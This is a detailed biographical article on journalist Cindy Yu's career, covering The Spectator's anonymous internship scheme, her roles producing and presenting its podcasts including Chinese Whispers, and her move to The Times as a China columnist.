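# Cindy Yu's career in journalism

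## How did Cindy Yu get from Oxford to The Spectator?

Cindy Yu is a British-Chinese journalist who has been a columnist and contributing editor at The Times since May 2025. Before that, she ran audio and video at The Spectator and hosted its China podcast, Chinese Whispers. The Spectator is a right-of-centre British weekly magazine of politics and culture, founded in 1828. In *Chinese whispers heard in London* (2022), Yu described it to Goldkorn as part of the British establishment and very close to the Conservative Party.

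Yu comes from Nanjing, in eastern China, and lived there until she moved to Britain at ten. In *I'd be the perfect communist shill*, a 2022 article for The Spectator, she wrote that she spoke no English before then. She read philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) at Oxford, apparently at Pembroke College, a degree that many British politicians and political journalists share. She later took a master's in contemporary Chinese studies, according to Quartz's *Cindy Yu, the podcaster explaining Chinese society to the West*, an interview from May 2021. That was also at Oxford, according to the speaker biography in Cliveden Literary Festival's *Cindy Yu* (2025). The University of Oxford's *Cindy Yu* page lists her as a guest on the Oxford China Centre's alumni podcast in June 2021, where she talked about her childhood in China, her best moments at the university and her job.

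Neither of Yu's degrees was in journalism. She told Goldkorn that she "fell into journalism through The Spectator", first as an intern and then on the staff. She also managed a store for Lidl, the German discount supermarket chain. It is hard to establish when she did that, but the way the magazine picks its interns provides part of the answer.

### The no-CV internship scheme

Every year The Spectator publishes a notice inviting applications for short internships, with a list of tasks to complete. In 2026 it offered internships in editorial, political gossip, broadcast, social media and data. Applicants choose one or more, do the tasks and send in the results with a covering letter but no CV. The letter may mention a postgraduate course in journalism, which the magazine takes as a sign of commitment, but it must not hint at where the applicant went to university. Fraser Nelson, who edited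 the magazine until 2024 and wrote most of these notices, repeatedly warned Oxford and Cambridge students against naming a student newspaper.

The markers of The Spectator's internship applications do not know whose work they are reading. Nelson explained in *Internships at The Spectator for 2020* that the human resources department gave each application a codename before any journalist saw it. He wrote in *The Spectator's 2022 internship scheme is now open* that the codenames were cities, such as Tokyo or Perth. Staff cut about 200 entries to 50 and then to 25, three of them scored each remaining entry out of 100, and the ten applicants with the highest averages got offers. He added that very little separated those ten from the next fifty.

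The numbers have hardly changed since. For 2026, The Spectator put them at about 200 applications for 12 places. Rejection does not seem to count against applicants. James Heale applied three times without success and is now the magazine's deputy political editor.

The broadcast tasks are small versions of a producer's ordinary work, and somebody with a phone and free editing software could do all of them. In 2026 applicants had to make either a video of up to three minutes on a recent Spectator article, a short podcast on Prime Minister's Questions (the weekly session in which members of Parliament question the prime minister), or three clips promoting a recent episode. They then did three shorter exercises from a list, such as pitching guests and topics for a show or identifying two things the magazine was doing wrong with its broadcasts. Tasks in other categories have been odder. In 2018,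 according to Press Gazette, would-be researchers could offer socioeconomic support for any two Beyoncé lyrics, and would-be editors could condense a long blog post by the political strategist Dominic Cummings to 500 words.

The Spectator goes to this much trouble over interns who stay for a week or two on low pay because it hires from among them. Nelson wrote in *Internships at The Spectator for summer 2018; no CVs, please* that the magazine had fewer than two dozen journalists in the building and rarely recruited, but looked to its interns when it did. When a job came up, it normally asked back the best intern of the year, according to Nelson in *Internships at The Spectator for summer 2017*. By 2024, Nelson wrote in *The Spectator’s 2024 no-CV internship scheme is now open*, about a third of the editorial staff had come through its internships.

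Most of the jobs were not writing jobs. Nelson wrote in *The Spectator’s internship scheme for 2021 is now open* that outsiders write almost all of the magazine, as they always have, while the people in the office commission and edit. This shaped what he wanted in an intern. In *Internships at The Spectator for summer 2016. No CVs, please*, he told good writers that the internship was probably not for them if they could not edit an audio file or make a short video, or work out how to. This made the internship a good way in for Yu, who would go on to run the magazine's podcasts.

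But the scheme that Yu entered was looser than the one that exists now. The Spectator dates her internship to 2015, and Nelson, in *Internships at The Spectator for summer 2015*, did not yet forbid CVs. He told applicants to leave their education off the CV, "if you send a CV at all". There were no separate categories and so no broadcast test. Applicants did some of five tasks:

- make a two-minute video explaining a topic from the magazine's website
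- write a sample post of 200 to 300 words for Coffee House, its politics blog
- work out how best to promote one magazine article online
- suggest three ideas for stories
- suggest two ways to promote articles better digitally

Three of the five are about video or digital promotion, so the bias towards production was already there, but the anonymity came later. "No CVs, please" entered the headline in 2016, and names stayed on the entries until 2019, when Nelson announced in *Internships at The Spectator for summer 2019; no CVs (or names!) please* that the tests would no longer show them. He later explained that the best intern one year had turned out to be Dan Hitchens, who comes from a family of well-known journalists. Nelson thought Hitchens had earned the place, but he preferred a process in which nobody could suspect otherwise.

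In the 2020 notice Nelson wrote that the judges did not even look at names, then introduced Yu as one of four former interns in the office with him. A reader could easily conclude that she had been chosen anonymously. If she was an intern in 2015, the people who chose her could see her name and might have had a CV of some kind, but she was supposed to leave out her Oxford education. That education would have looked good on any application, whereas the scheme's best-known successes are people whose CVs might have counted against them, such as Katherine Forster, who was 48 and had never worked in journalism. Yu's degree was in PPE, the one subject Nelson liked to mock, and year after year he promised remedial training to anyone who had studied it.

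### Intern, store manager, podcast editor

In the 2020 notice, Nelson called Yu the magazine's podcast editor and "a Lidl store manager before she joined us". The natural reading is that she ran a supermarket, won an internship and then got a job. The 2022 notice seems to support that order, since Nelson listed Lidl store managers among past interns, along with Oxford dons, teachers and lawyers.

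The date of Yu's internship makes it doubtful that she managed a Lidl store first. The Spectator printed a list of former interns with its notices for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and all three give her year as 2015. She was at most 21 that summer. Any earlier job at Lidl would have come before or during her first degree, and it is hard to believe that the company put a teenager or a full-time student in charge of a store.

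Both accounts can be true if "joined us" means the staff job. On that reading, Yu was an intern in 2015 while still studying, then had three years to finish at Oxford, take the master's and work for Lidl before returning to the magazine in 2018. The scheme's rules allowed this, because in 2015 Nelson turned away only applicants with more than two years of full-time education left. He also said that he had no vacancies at the time, and that when one arose the magazine would invite the best of its past interns back.

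A remark from early 2019 also supports this. In *Apply now*, a notice for an extra round of internships with a deadline of 4 February, Nelson mentioned that the last two people he had hired for the editorial team were a former barman and a former Lidl store manager. He named neither, but the second is almost certainly Yu, and the first is probably John Connolly, now the news editor, who had been working in a hotel. Nelson was talking about people he had hired, and he linked the Lidl job to the hiring.

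Still, this sequence is an inference. Nelson never set out the steps in order in any of these notices, and his line about interns who had been Lidl store managers sits awkwardly with it. (He may simply have been listing everything that his former interns had ever done.)

The year 2015 is also less certain than its appearance in three lists suggests. Each list is an updated copy of the one before, so they count as one piece of evidence, and their years are not reliable. Nelson's 2024 list and The Spectator's 2025 list date Max Jeffery's internship to 2018 and Lukas Degutis's to 2022, but the 2026 list gives 2020 for Jeffery and 2021 for Degutis.

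Two other entries look wrong in every version. Forster and Madeleine Kearns, a former teacher, both appear under 2018. But Nelson had already praised a former teacher and a mother of three seeking a new career as among his best recent interns in the notice for that summer's internships. That notice closed on 15 May 2018, before the new interns could start. The two he praised are almost certainly Kearns and Forster, so the lists date them at least a year too late.

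The same sentence in the 2018 notice mentions a third intern, "a PPE graduate". If that was Yu, her internship came well after 2015, perhaps in 2017, and she could have worked at Lidl first. But nothing in the notice connects the phrase to her, and the magazine saw enough PPE students for Nelson to keep a running joke about them. The earlier date is still more likely. Whoever revised the list for 2026 checked the years closely enough to change two of them, and left Yu's alone. But a two-year mistake, like the one over Jeffery, would be enough to put the order of her internship and Lidl back in doubt.

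Yu was most likely hired between the late spring and the end of 2018, about three years after her internship if the lists are right. In the spring of 2018, Nelson was advertising for an intern to work on podcast editing, video and social media. He said the political interns would work with the journalist Katy Balls but named nobody for the podcasts, which suggests but doesn't prove that the magazine had no podcast editor yet. By the start of February 2019, he was counting a former Lidl store manager among his last two hires. Later that year, he wrote that the magazine had hired three of its former interns in 2018, and Yu was probably one of them.

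Within a year of joining the staff, Yu had a role in the internship scheme. In its 2019 notice, The Spectator included a separate broadcast category, with a podcast on Prime Minister's Questions among the tasks, and told applicants that they would be working with "our podcast editor (and ex-intern) Cindy Yu".

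## What did she do as The Spectator's podcast and broadcast editor?

Yu worked on The Spectator's podcasts before she had a job there. The oldest entries on her author page are articles about China. One is about then-chancellor George Osborne's visit there in September 2015, which supports the 2015 date for her internship. In July 2016, as Theresa May became prime minister, Yu was posting new episodes of two podcasts on which she did not speak. She had probably come back to help for the summer.

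By late August 2018, Yu was a producer at The Spectator and had probably joined its staff. The notes to *The Edition*, the magazine's weekly podcast, list her in the credits for an episode about the new currency Venezuela introduced on 20 August.

Her first title, podcast editor, may well date from the same month. The earliest clear use of it is in her own article from early 2019, on her author page, offering Liam Fox, then the trade secretary, tips for saving money on a £100,000 podcast. Nelson still called her podcast editor in the internship notice for 2020.

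Yu was broadcast editor by the late spring of 2021. Nelson used the title in that year's internship notice, which closed on 11 June, and the Oxford students Brown, Shah and colleagues (2021) used it the same day in *Episode 2* of their China Centre podcast. The magazine had since started making videos, which is probably why her title changed.

Her last title was assistant editor (broadcast). On a British publication, an assistant editor is a senior journalist, not the editor's assistant. She was promoted after October 2022, when Goldkorn introduced her as broadcast editor, and before Nelson published the 2024 internship notice. She still had the title in 2025, when The Orwell Foundation used it in announcing her as a judge of its prize for political writing.

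The Spectator called her "Head of broadcast" in its 2026 internship notice, after she had left. The phrase describes her work fairly, but it was almost certainly never her formal title. The magazine listed her as assistant editor in its 2024 and 2025 notices, and her author page still describes her as a former assistant editor.

### The job

For her first year and a half or so, Yu mostly produced programmes that other people presented. The weekly podcast is the clearest example because its credits are unusually full. Of the 37 episodes from late August 2018 to 16 May 2019, she is credited as a producer on 29 and as a presenter on none. The Spectator journalists Lara Prendergast, Isabel Hardman and Katy Balls took turns presenting. Yu usually produced the podcast with one other person, most often Alastair Thomas or Siva Thangarajah.

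By early 2020, Yu was a "one-person podcast team", as The Spectator put it in *Wanted*, an advert for a podcast producer that closed on 28 February. She produced nine regular podcasts, which together had more than 1.5 million downloads a month.

The same advert gives a good idea of her working day. The new producer would need a decent idea for the daily politics podcast by eight in the morning. For the weekly one, they would have to look through the new issue of the magazine and come up with three topics and the guests to discuss them. They would also help on the news desk and write the occasional item for Steerpike, the magazine's gossip column. Applicants chose from a list of tasks that included drafting guest line-ups, writing scripts and suggesting songs to end episodes with. (Eurovision entries were not allowed.)

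Within a year, Max Jeffery, another former intern, became the second member of the team, and he was later Yu's deputy. In early 2021, Nelson wrote in *Wanted*, an advert for a third producer, that the two of them had so far made all of the magazine's podcasts and videos. The Spectator had launched its YouTube channel, Spectator TV, only a few months earlier. By January 2024, when The Spectator advertised for another producer, the broadcast team had four posts, out of about 30 journalists in all. The tasks listed in that advert included suggesting better recording equipment, "bearing in mind our budget is not big".

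As editor, Yu began managing the people who made The Spectator's podcasts, and she kept making podcasts herself. Goldkorn wrote in 2022 that Yu was in charge of all the magazine's audio and video shows. But by the spring of 2025 The Spectator had a separate head of podcasts, Oscar Edmondson, and it is unclear how he and Yu divided the work.

Yu was also responsible for the broadcast interns. In 2020 Nelson told applicants that they would help Yu produce the podcasts and did not need much audio experience, as long as they were willing to learn. The tests for interns were nearly the same as those for the producer's job advertised that February, and both included a seven-minute podcast on Prime Minister's Questions. An internship with Yu was therefore close to a trial for a job on her team. Edmondson was an intern in 2021, when Yu oversaw the broadcast interns, and by early 2023 he was sharing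 production credits with her.

### Coffee House Shots

Yu most regularly presented Coffee House Shots, a podcast named after the magazine's politics blog. The Spectator has described it as "concise daily political analysis". In a typical episode, a presenter questions two people for 10 to 20 minutes about the day's main story in Westminster. Usually both are Spectator journalists, but sometimes one is an outside expert, such as a former civil servant or a pollster. At busy times there is more than one episode a day. During the 2019 general election, Yu promised listeners at least one every day, and the team also recorded a live show.

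Yu often both produced and presented an episode, so she would help choose the subject, find the guests and put the recording together, then ask the questions. Her author page lists eight episodes from March to May 2023. She presented seven, of which she produced three alone and three with Jeffery or Edmondson. The format left her little room for her own opinions, since her role was to get the political staff to explain theirs.

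The pace was fastest during the pandemic. On 22 September 2020, Boris Johnson ordered pubs to close at 10 p.m., and Yu spent a 20-minute episode discussing with Balls and James Forsyth, the political editor, whether tighter restrictions would follow. Johnson addressed the country on television that evening, and the next day Yu asked the same two colleagues whether he was right to blame the public for the rise in cases. A day later, Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, announced a plan to subsidise wages, and she discussed it in a third episode with Balls and Kate Andrews, who covered economics. Yu also presented and co-produced The Edition that week.

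The daily and weekly podcasts sometimes covered the same story. At the start of October 2020, Yu, Forsyth and Nelson talked on Coffee House Shots about Andy Preston, the mayor of Middlesbrough, who had refused to accept a local lockdown. Within a fortnight, Preston was a guest on The Edition, which Yu was presenting.

Four years later, during the Conservative leadership contest, an episode of the daily podcast went out of date within a day. After James Cleverly came first in the vote that reduced the field to three, Yu talked to James Heale in a 12-minute episode that treated Cleverly's place in the final as nearly certain. The only question seemed to be whether he would face Kemi Badenoch or Robert Jenrick. The next day, Conservative MPs eliminated him, and The Spectator published a 13-minute episode called "Tory leadership: what on earth just happened?".

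Badenoch won the contest in November 2024, beating Jenrick by more than 12,000 votes. Yu presented an 18-minute episode on the result with Balls and Michael Gove, a former Conservative cabinet minister who had succeeded Nelson as editor of The Spectator a few weeks earlier. She interviewed Gove again in March 2025 on Saturday Shots, a weekend edition, when she asked him and Heale whether Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, was really a Tory.

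The Coffee House Shots episode *Can Starmer charm Trump?* (2025) is typical of Yu's last months in the job. It came out on 27 February, while Starmer was in Washington seeking American guarantees for Ukraine after a peace deal. Yu presented and produced the 12-minute episode. Heale discussed the politics, and Peter Quentin, a former adviser to the defence secretary Ben Wallace, discussed defence. Yu had used the same format in The Spectator's *Can Lammy charm Trump?*, made when David Lammy was still shadow foreign secretary. Her guests then were Heale and Charles Grant, director of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank.

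Yu is best known for Chinese Whispers, which she started in July 2020, but British politics took up more of her time on air, at least at first. Of 19 consecutive items on her author page from December 2020 to February 2021, 13 are episodes of Coffee House Shots that she presented, on subjects such as school closures, vaccines and Brexit. Four are episodes of Chinese Whispers, and two are articles about China.

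By the end the balance had shifted, and the 17 items from January to April 2025 include eight episodes of Coffee House Shots and seven of Chinese Whispers. But this count covers only what went out under Yu's name. Most of the programmes she oversaw for other presenters do not appear on her author page, and few of them had anything to do with China.

When China was the main story, Yu sometimes appeared as a guest instead of presenting. Nelson presented an episode in April 2023 on whether Xi Jinping could bring peace to Ukraine, with Yu as one of three guests. In November 2024, Heale asked her and Balls about Starmer's first meeting with Xi. But Yu herself presented a March 2023 episode on Sunak's China policy, in which she interviewed Balls and Sophia Gaston, a foreign policy specialist at the think tank Policy Exchange.

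Yu, by then a Times columnist, returned to Coffee House Shots as a guest in early 2026 to discuss Starmer's visit to China. Patrick Gibbons, who had shared a production credit with her a year earlier, presented the episode.

### Her other programmes

The magazine's weekly podcast was called The Spectator Podcast when Yu began producing it. The Spectator renamed it The Edition during the 2019 election campaign, when it redesigned all its podcasts, and Yu told listeners that nothing else had changed. Episodes run about 30 to 40 minutes and usually cover three articles from the new issue, with their writers and outside guests.

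Yu was at various times a producer, guest and presenter on the podcast. She produced it from 2018 and was also a guest on two early episodes. In November 2018 she discussed China's social credit system, under which the authorities planned to rate citizens' behaviour. In March 2019 she talked about Shanghai's marriage market, where parents look for partners for their grown-up children. She had just written about the market for the magazine. By the autumn of 2020 she was presenting as well as producing, and the subjects had become much broader. One episode covered the American presidential debate, a defence of "wokeness" and men-only clubs. In the summer of 2022 she was a guest again, with the historian Rana Mitter, to discuss China's falling birth rate.

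On Spectator Out Loud, writers read their articles aloud. Several episodes from the autumn of 2020 appear under Yu's name but without credits, so she may have produced them, presented them or both. She later took part as a writer, reading her article on the lack of East Asians in British public life in a March 2023 episode that Edmondson produced and presented. She read others in 2024, including one on Chinese hostility to the Japanese in the episode that also had Nelson's farewell as editor.

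Yu also produced series that other people presented. The 2020 internship notice mentions three on which interns would assist her: Americano, about the United States; the Book Club, about new books; and Women With Balls, in which Katy Balls interviews women about their careers. Yu's author page also lists two of the magazine's sponsored programmes from around the end of 2019. One was about smart meters, and the other, which the Swedish energy company Vattenfall paid for, was about how factories could cut their carbon emissions.

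Yu's role on Spectator TV is less clear. The Spectator's *Wanted*, an undated advert for a research producer, credits a broadcast team of four with setting up the channel. But Nelson's advert from early 2021 shows that only Yu and Jeffery had been producing the videos until then, so they must have done most of the early work.

The channel was on air by September 2020. That month Andrew Neil, the magazine's chairman, interviewed Graham Brady, the leader of the Conservative backbenchers, who said he had enough votes to defeat the government over its emergency Covid powers. Yu wrote a news story about the interview for the website and presented that week's Edition, on which Brady was a guest.

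Spectator TV grew quickly. In the undated advert, the magazine said the channel often had more than a million views a month and its podcasts had passed two million downloads. In the advert for the producer's job that closed in January 2024, it said the channel had gained more than 140,000 subscribers in a year. Yu ran the department throughout, but these figures also depended on well-known presenters and guests, and on the general growth of podcasts and online video.

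## How did Chinese Whispers begin, run and end?

Chinese Whispers grew out of stories Yu told at work. She told Quartz that she used to talk about her childhood in China at editorial conferences and with her editor. She thought most people in the West had never been to China, and that those who had usually went on a short holiday. She told Goldkorn that her editor was a Scot with only a passing interest in the country. She didn't name him, but he was almost certainly Fraser Nelson. By talking about ordinary things, such as what her mother would think of something or what it was like to grow up with her grandmother, they came to see how much China specialists took for granted that he had never heard. Yu already produced podcasts for a living, so a podcast seemed the natural way to share this knowledge.

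Yu said that the idea for Chinese Whispers was a few years old by the time it launched, and that only the lack of a name had held it back. She had probably started her staff job less than two years before the launch, so either she was speaking loosely or the idea dates from her time as an intern and occasional helper. She said the pandemic finally gave them a chance to sit down and think, although she can't have had much time to spare in a podcast team of one or two people.

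Chinese Whispers is named after a children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next and the last player says aloud what they heard. Americans call the game Telephone, and Yu said they kept asking her about the title. She had wanted a name that was a bit of fun but avoided the usual clichés about China. She also thought it suited a good deal of British reporting on China, in which rumours went back and forth because there were too few journalists on the ground. She didn't blame the journalists, since the Chinese government made their work so difficult.

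The first episode of The Spectator's *Chinese Whispers* came out on 6 July 2020, within a week of Beijing imposing a national security law on Hong Kong. In the 27-minute episode, *What does Beijing want with Hong Kong?*, Yu discussed the question with Kerry Brown, an academic and former diplomat, and Jennifer Creery, a journalist in the city. Creery returned a year later for *Hong Kong's National Security Law, one year on*. By then the authorities had arrested opposition leaders and journalists, and the pro-democracy newspaper Apple Daily had closed.

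### The format

Yu made a new episode every two weeks. The Spectator's episode notes give dates for the first 22, up to 3 May 2021, and all of them came out on a Monday. The only gap of more than a fortnight was three weeks at Christmas. She interviewed one guest in 15 of these episodes and two in six. The notes for the other, an hour-long episode on China's response to Covid, do not name the guests. The first ten episodes typically lasted just under half an hour, and the last ten about 36 minutes.

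Yu sometimes rescheduled an episode to keep up with the news. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Yu had an episode out by that Friday. Her guest was Brian Hioe, a journalist in Taipei, who said that most people there were less worried than foreigners might expect. That October, she interviewed Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, and Victor Shih, a political scientist, before and after the Communist Party congress at which Xi Jinping began his third term as leader.

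The podcast was for people who knew little about China. Yu told Quartz that when Huawei, Hong Kong or the Uyghurs came up, many people did not know the background and felt it was too late to ask. She wanted each episode to give these listeners a starting point and to explain how Chinese people saw the subject. In January 2021, for example, the historian James Millward explained the history behind Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. Two years later he returned to discuss reports that many of the re-education camps there had closed, and Yu pointed listeners to the first interview for background.

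Yu told Goldkorn that she chose guests for what they knew, not to hear a particular opinion. She asked herself whether someone was a reliable and responsible voice on the subject. Most of her guests were academics, journalists or former officials, and many had just published a book. Regulars included Rana Mitter, who appeared at least five times, and Brown and the journalist Isabel Hilton, who each appeared at least four times.

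Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, fits this rule less well. He was Yu's guest in March 2023, while Xi was visiting Vladimir Putin in Moscow. He knew his subject, but The Spectator also introduced him in its notes as an "eloquent and informed advocate of Beijing's perspective", so his viewpoint was clearly part of the reason for inviting him. Yu warned listeners that they would probably disagree with most of what he said, and that she had disagreed with some of it herself. They had recorded most of the interview two weeks earlier, and Zhou agreed to come back to discuss the visit.

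Yu usually wrote the introductions in the first person, often drawing on her own life. She also helped produce many of the episodes, in later years with Joe Bedell-Brill, Max Mitchell or Patrick Gibbons. The podcast had a few offshoots. In the autumn of 2022 The Spectator invited listeners to register for a planned newsletter, and in June 2024 it sold tickets to a Chinese wine lunch with Yu. On 19 October 2024 she recorded an episode in front of an audience at the Battle of Ideas, a festival of debates in London. She and three guests spent an hour and a half discussing whether China was in decline.

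### The subjects

Politics and foreign policy took up much of the podcast, but Yu told Quartz that she most enjoyed society and culture. She got the idea for an episode on drinking from her colleagues at The Spectator, who liked to go to the pub after work. She told Goldkorn that she had watched British people shiver on the pavement in December with pints of beer and thought this would never happen in China. The episode must have come out between May 2021 and April 2022, most likely in the winter of 2021–22.

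Yu often covered the same subject in her articles and on the podcast. In spring 2022 she wrote a column about Chinese cinema, titled "The closing of the Chinese mind" on her author page. On 27 June she released an episode on the directors who emerged after the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's political campaign of 1966 to 1976. Chris Berry, a professor of film studies, explained how living through the upheaval had driven directors such as Chen Kaige and Zhang Yimou, and how box office returns had later come to determine what Chinese directors made. He returned in April 2023 to discuss Hollywood's attempts to please both Chinese audiences and censors.

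The episode that best suits the podcast's name is probably the one on social credit, from 13 June 2022. Many Western reports had described a single system that watched every Chinese citizen and gave each one a score. Yu asked three specialists how the story had gone wrong. Vincent Brussee, a researcher at a German think tank, had found that most of the targets were companies. He doubted that the technology for a more ambitious system existed, since he had needed a fax machine when he worked in China in 2019. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale, said that "social credit" was a loose term for several schemes, including financial records and blacklists of companies that broke safety rules. He thought Western reporters had really been writing about their own fears of technology.

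On 1 May 2023 Yu interviewed Karoline Kan, a journalist who has written a book about growing up as a Chinese millennial, about youth unemployment. Official figures had shown that about a fifth of Chinese people aged 16 to 24 were out of work. She and Kan discussed why young people online were comparing themselves to Kong Yiji, a failed scholar in a short story by Lu Xun, and why the best-educated generation in China's history had such poor prospects.

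Some subjects were lighter. In 2024 Yu made episodes about Taylor Swift's Chinese fans, the anger in China when Lionel Messi sat out a match in Hong Kong, and the amount of sex in Marco Polo's travels. These episodes usually led to a more serious question. The Messi episode was also about online nationalism, and the Marco Polo episode was also about how far to trust foreigners' accounts of China.

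Chinese Whispers only occasionally covered British politics, the main subject of Yu's other podcast work. Sam Hogg, who wrote a newsletter on how Westminster saw China, was her guest on the day Liz Truss won the Conservative leadership in September 2022. He returned before the 2024 general election to discuss what a Labour government might change.

Episodes from the podcast's last few months illustrate its range. On 27 January 2025, the former diplomat Charlie Parton explained the United Front, the Communist Party's work to win influence among people outside the party, including abroad. The United Front was in the news because of a spy scandal involving a Chinese business associate of Prince Andrew. Four weeks later, Yu and two guests discussed a huge dam that China planned to build in Tibet, on a river that flows into India and Bangladesh.

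On 10 March, two days before the centenary of Sun Yat-sen's death, Mitter discussed Sun, who is widely seen as the founder of modern China. Yu opened the episode by mentioning a statue of Sun she had seen in Taipei, which she recognised because a larger version stands in the centre of her native Nanjing. Mitter thought that Sun was much less famous worldwide than Mao, but that his ideas about infrastructure and social welfare had interested developing countries.

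The episode of 10 February 2025, *Have America's chips controls backfired?*, was unusual because it was a debate. At 57 minutes, it was also one of the longest. The United States had begun restricting China's access to advanced computer chips under Donald Trump and had tightened the restrictions under Joe Biden. Chinese companies such as Huawei and DeepSeek had made progress anyway, and some people argued that the restrictions had pushed China to develop its own technology. The Spectator introduced the guests as Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China who worked for a non-profit, and Steve Hsu, a physicist and start-up founder. Yu had covered the basics in July 2022 with Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British intelligence service MI6. They discussed why chips mattered and why China was struggling to make enough of its own.

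### Episodes, ratings and an award nomination

Yu made about 120 episodes of The Spectator's *Chinese Whispers*, not counting the farewell compilation. Apple listed 117 in early March 2025, which matches the numbering on Podurama, another podcast directory, where the 24 February episode is number 117 and the last regular one, from 7 April, is number 120. Podurama's list runs to 122 because it also includes the compilation and an advert for a different Spectator podcast. A third directory, Pod Engine, lists 123 items, but it is unclear what the extra one is.

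An episode every fortnight from July 2020 to April 2025 would have made 125, so if the figure of 120 is right, Yu missed only about five.

It is much harder to tell how many people listened. The download figures in The Spectator's job adverts cover all its podcasts, and Chinese Whispers may have accounted for only a small part. Rephonic, another directory, gives The Spectator's podcast an average of 4.7 out of 5 from 772 ratings. Reviewers praised Yu's interviewing and the variety of views, and a few complained about the sound. But most people who rate a podcast like it, and 772 ratings could come from a small audience or a large one.

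The podcast also earned Yu a nomination at the first Political Podcast Awards, in January 2025. iNHouse Communications' *Finalists for the Political Podcast Awards 2025* lists her as one of three finalists for Rising Star, with Kiran Stacey of The Guardian and Sascha O'Sullivan of Politico. The category was odd for someone who had presented the same podcast for four and a half years, though most of the other shortlisted podcasts were about British politics and many had famous presenters.

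O'Sullivan won, as Podnews reported in *Alastair Campbell and Rory Stewart crowned at the UK Political Podcasts Awards* (2025). Every shortlisted podcast also competed for two general prizes, the People's Choice and Podcast of the Year. The Spectator asked listeners for their votes in the People's Choice in the notes to both January episodes. Political Currency, presented by the former politicians George Osborne and Ed Balls, won that prize, and The Rest Is Politics won Podcast of the Year.

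### The last episodes

The Spectator announced the end of Chinese Whispers in the notes to the episode of 24 March 2025, less than two months after the awards. It said Yu would join The Times and The Sunday Times later that year to write a regular column on China, and that listeners could follow her work through her free Substack newsletter. The notes gave no reason for closing the podcast instead of finding another presenter. But Yu had started it from her own experience and presented it throughout, so a successor would have had to make a rather different programme.

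Yu did not treat the last two regular episodes as a farewell. In the first, the journalist Bob Davis discussed his interviews with the officials who had shaped American policy on China over several administrations. In the second, on 7 April, Yu asked what the Communist Party means when it calls a foreigner "an old friend of the Chinese people". The party uses the phrase to honour people who have helped it, such as the American diplomat Henry Kissinger. Her guests were Anne-Marie Brady, one of the first scholars to study the term, and Ryan Ho Kilpatrick, a journalist in Hong Kong.

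The farewell episode, on 5 May, was a compilation of seven earlier discussions that Yu produced with Gibbons. It began with the journalist Bill Hayton on what it means to be Chinese and ended with Parton and the historian William Kirby on why China would not invade Taiwan. The extracts in between covered foreigners living in China, American help with China's economic boom, the Cultural Revolution, Xi's third term and relations with Europe. Her author page gives the length as 108 minutes, probably a slip for 98, since the podcast feed lists 1 hour, 37 minutes and 57 seconds.

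Several listeners left reviews saying they were sorry the podcast was ending. One wrote that Yu's articles for The Times would not make up for the loss, and another wondered why the podcast was stopping when its subject had never been more relevant. On 10 September 2025 an 18-minute sample of Quite right!, a new Spectator podcast with Michael Gove and the journalist Madeline Grant, appeared in the feed. One reviewer, who had hoped for a new episode of Chinese Whispers, was dismayed.

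## Where has she worked as a China commentator, and what came after The Spectator?

Yu wrote about China throughout her time on The Spectator's staff, often in quick response to the news. In the spring of 2022, when the authorities locked down Shanghai to stop a Covid outbreak, she wrote three articles in five weeks, according to the dates on The Spectator's Australian site. The first, on 6 April, opened with the complaint that "they've politicised this disease". The second, in the issue of 23 April, was about people who protested against the lockdown. By the time the third appeared, on 11 May, the city's daily cases had fallen from more than 27,000 to just over 2,000, and the World Health Organization had turned against China's policy.

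*Why I'm grieving for China* (2022), a more personal article, appeared in the issue of 3 December, just after protests against Covid restrictions had spread to several Chinese cities. It begins at Yu's school in Nanjing, where she used to belt out the national anthem at the weekly flag-raising ceremony, proud that the country was growing richer and more powerful. She often wrote about her own life in her articles, as she did in her introductions to Chinese Whispers.

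Her foreign policy articles seem to have had less of this. In late April 2023, just after then foreign secretary James Cleverly set out a new policy on China, Yu asked whether it could prevent a second cold war. She contrasted it with a "characteristically punchy" speech Liz Truss had given a year earlier.

That November, ahead of the COP28 climate summit in Dubai, she wrote a cover story for the magazine on how Chinese companies had come to lead the world in solar power, batteries and electric cars. Rishi Sunak had recently put off a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. Yu reported that his advisers had told him the earlier date would hand China the British market for electric cars. She discussed the article on The Edition with Akshat Rathi, a climate reporter at Bloomberg.

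Yu often started with popular culture. In January 2024, days before Taiwan's presidential election, she wrote about Mayday, a Taiwanese rock band that the Chinese authorities were investigating for miming at its concerts in Shanghai. A Taiwanese official had told Reuters that Beijing invented the case because the band would not say something nice about China before the vote. A year later she wrote about RedNote, a Chinese social media app she had used since the pandemic, when she couldn't visit China. Americans were joining it in large numbers because their government was about to ban TikTok, and Yu barely recognised what she saw there.

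She also reviewed books about China and by writers of Chinese descent, and very occasionally wrote about other subjects, such as a British plan to restrict people suspected of smuggling migrants. She continued to review books after she left the staff. Her author page at The Spectator includes a review, published after her last episodes as a presenter, of Alice Mah's memoir about visiting her great-grandfather's village in southern China.

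Yu has also written for the Daily Telegraph and the American magazine Foreign Policy, according to her literary agency, David Higham Associates. Her other biographies repeat this, but it is unclear what she wrote for either publication or when.

The agency also announced that Yu was working on her first book, about the history of the People's Republic of China and its demography. It called her assistant editor of The Spectator, so the announcement must have been made between late 2022 and the spring of 2025. The book had probably not come out by August 2025, since the Cliveden Literary Festival's biography of her from that month does not mention it.

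### Broadcasting and events

Yu's biographies describe her as a frequent commentator on China, but the broadcasters they list have changed. Her biography for the 2019 Battle of Ideas seems to have included Sky News. While she was broadcast editor, the Institute of Art and Ideas, which organises and films public debates, listed RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, and the BBC's World Service and world television channel. By 2025 the list was the BBC, TalkTV, RTÉ News, Channel 4 and GB News. GB News began broadcasting in 2021 and TalkTV in 2022.

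The 2025 list is less well supported than it looks, because the Cliveden Literary Festival, The Orwell Foundation and a speakers' agency all use the same sentence, which presumably came from Yu or someone who represents her. These biographies are the only evidence of her work with any of the six broadcasters, and they give no programmes or dates. There is no particular reason to doubt that she appeared on all six, but the word "frequent" gives little idea of how often.

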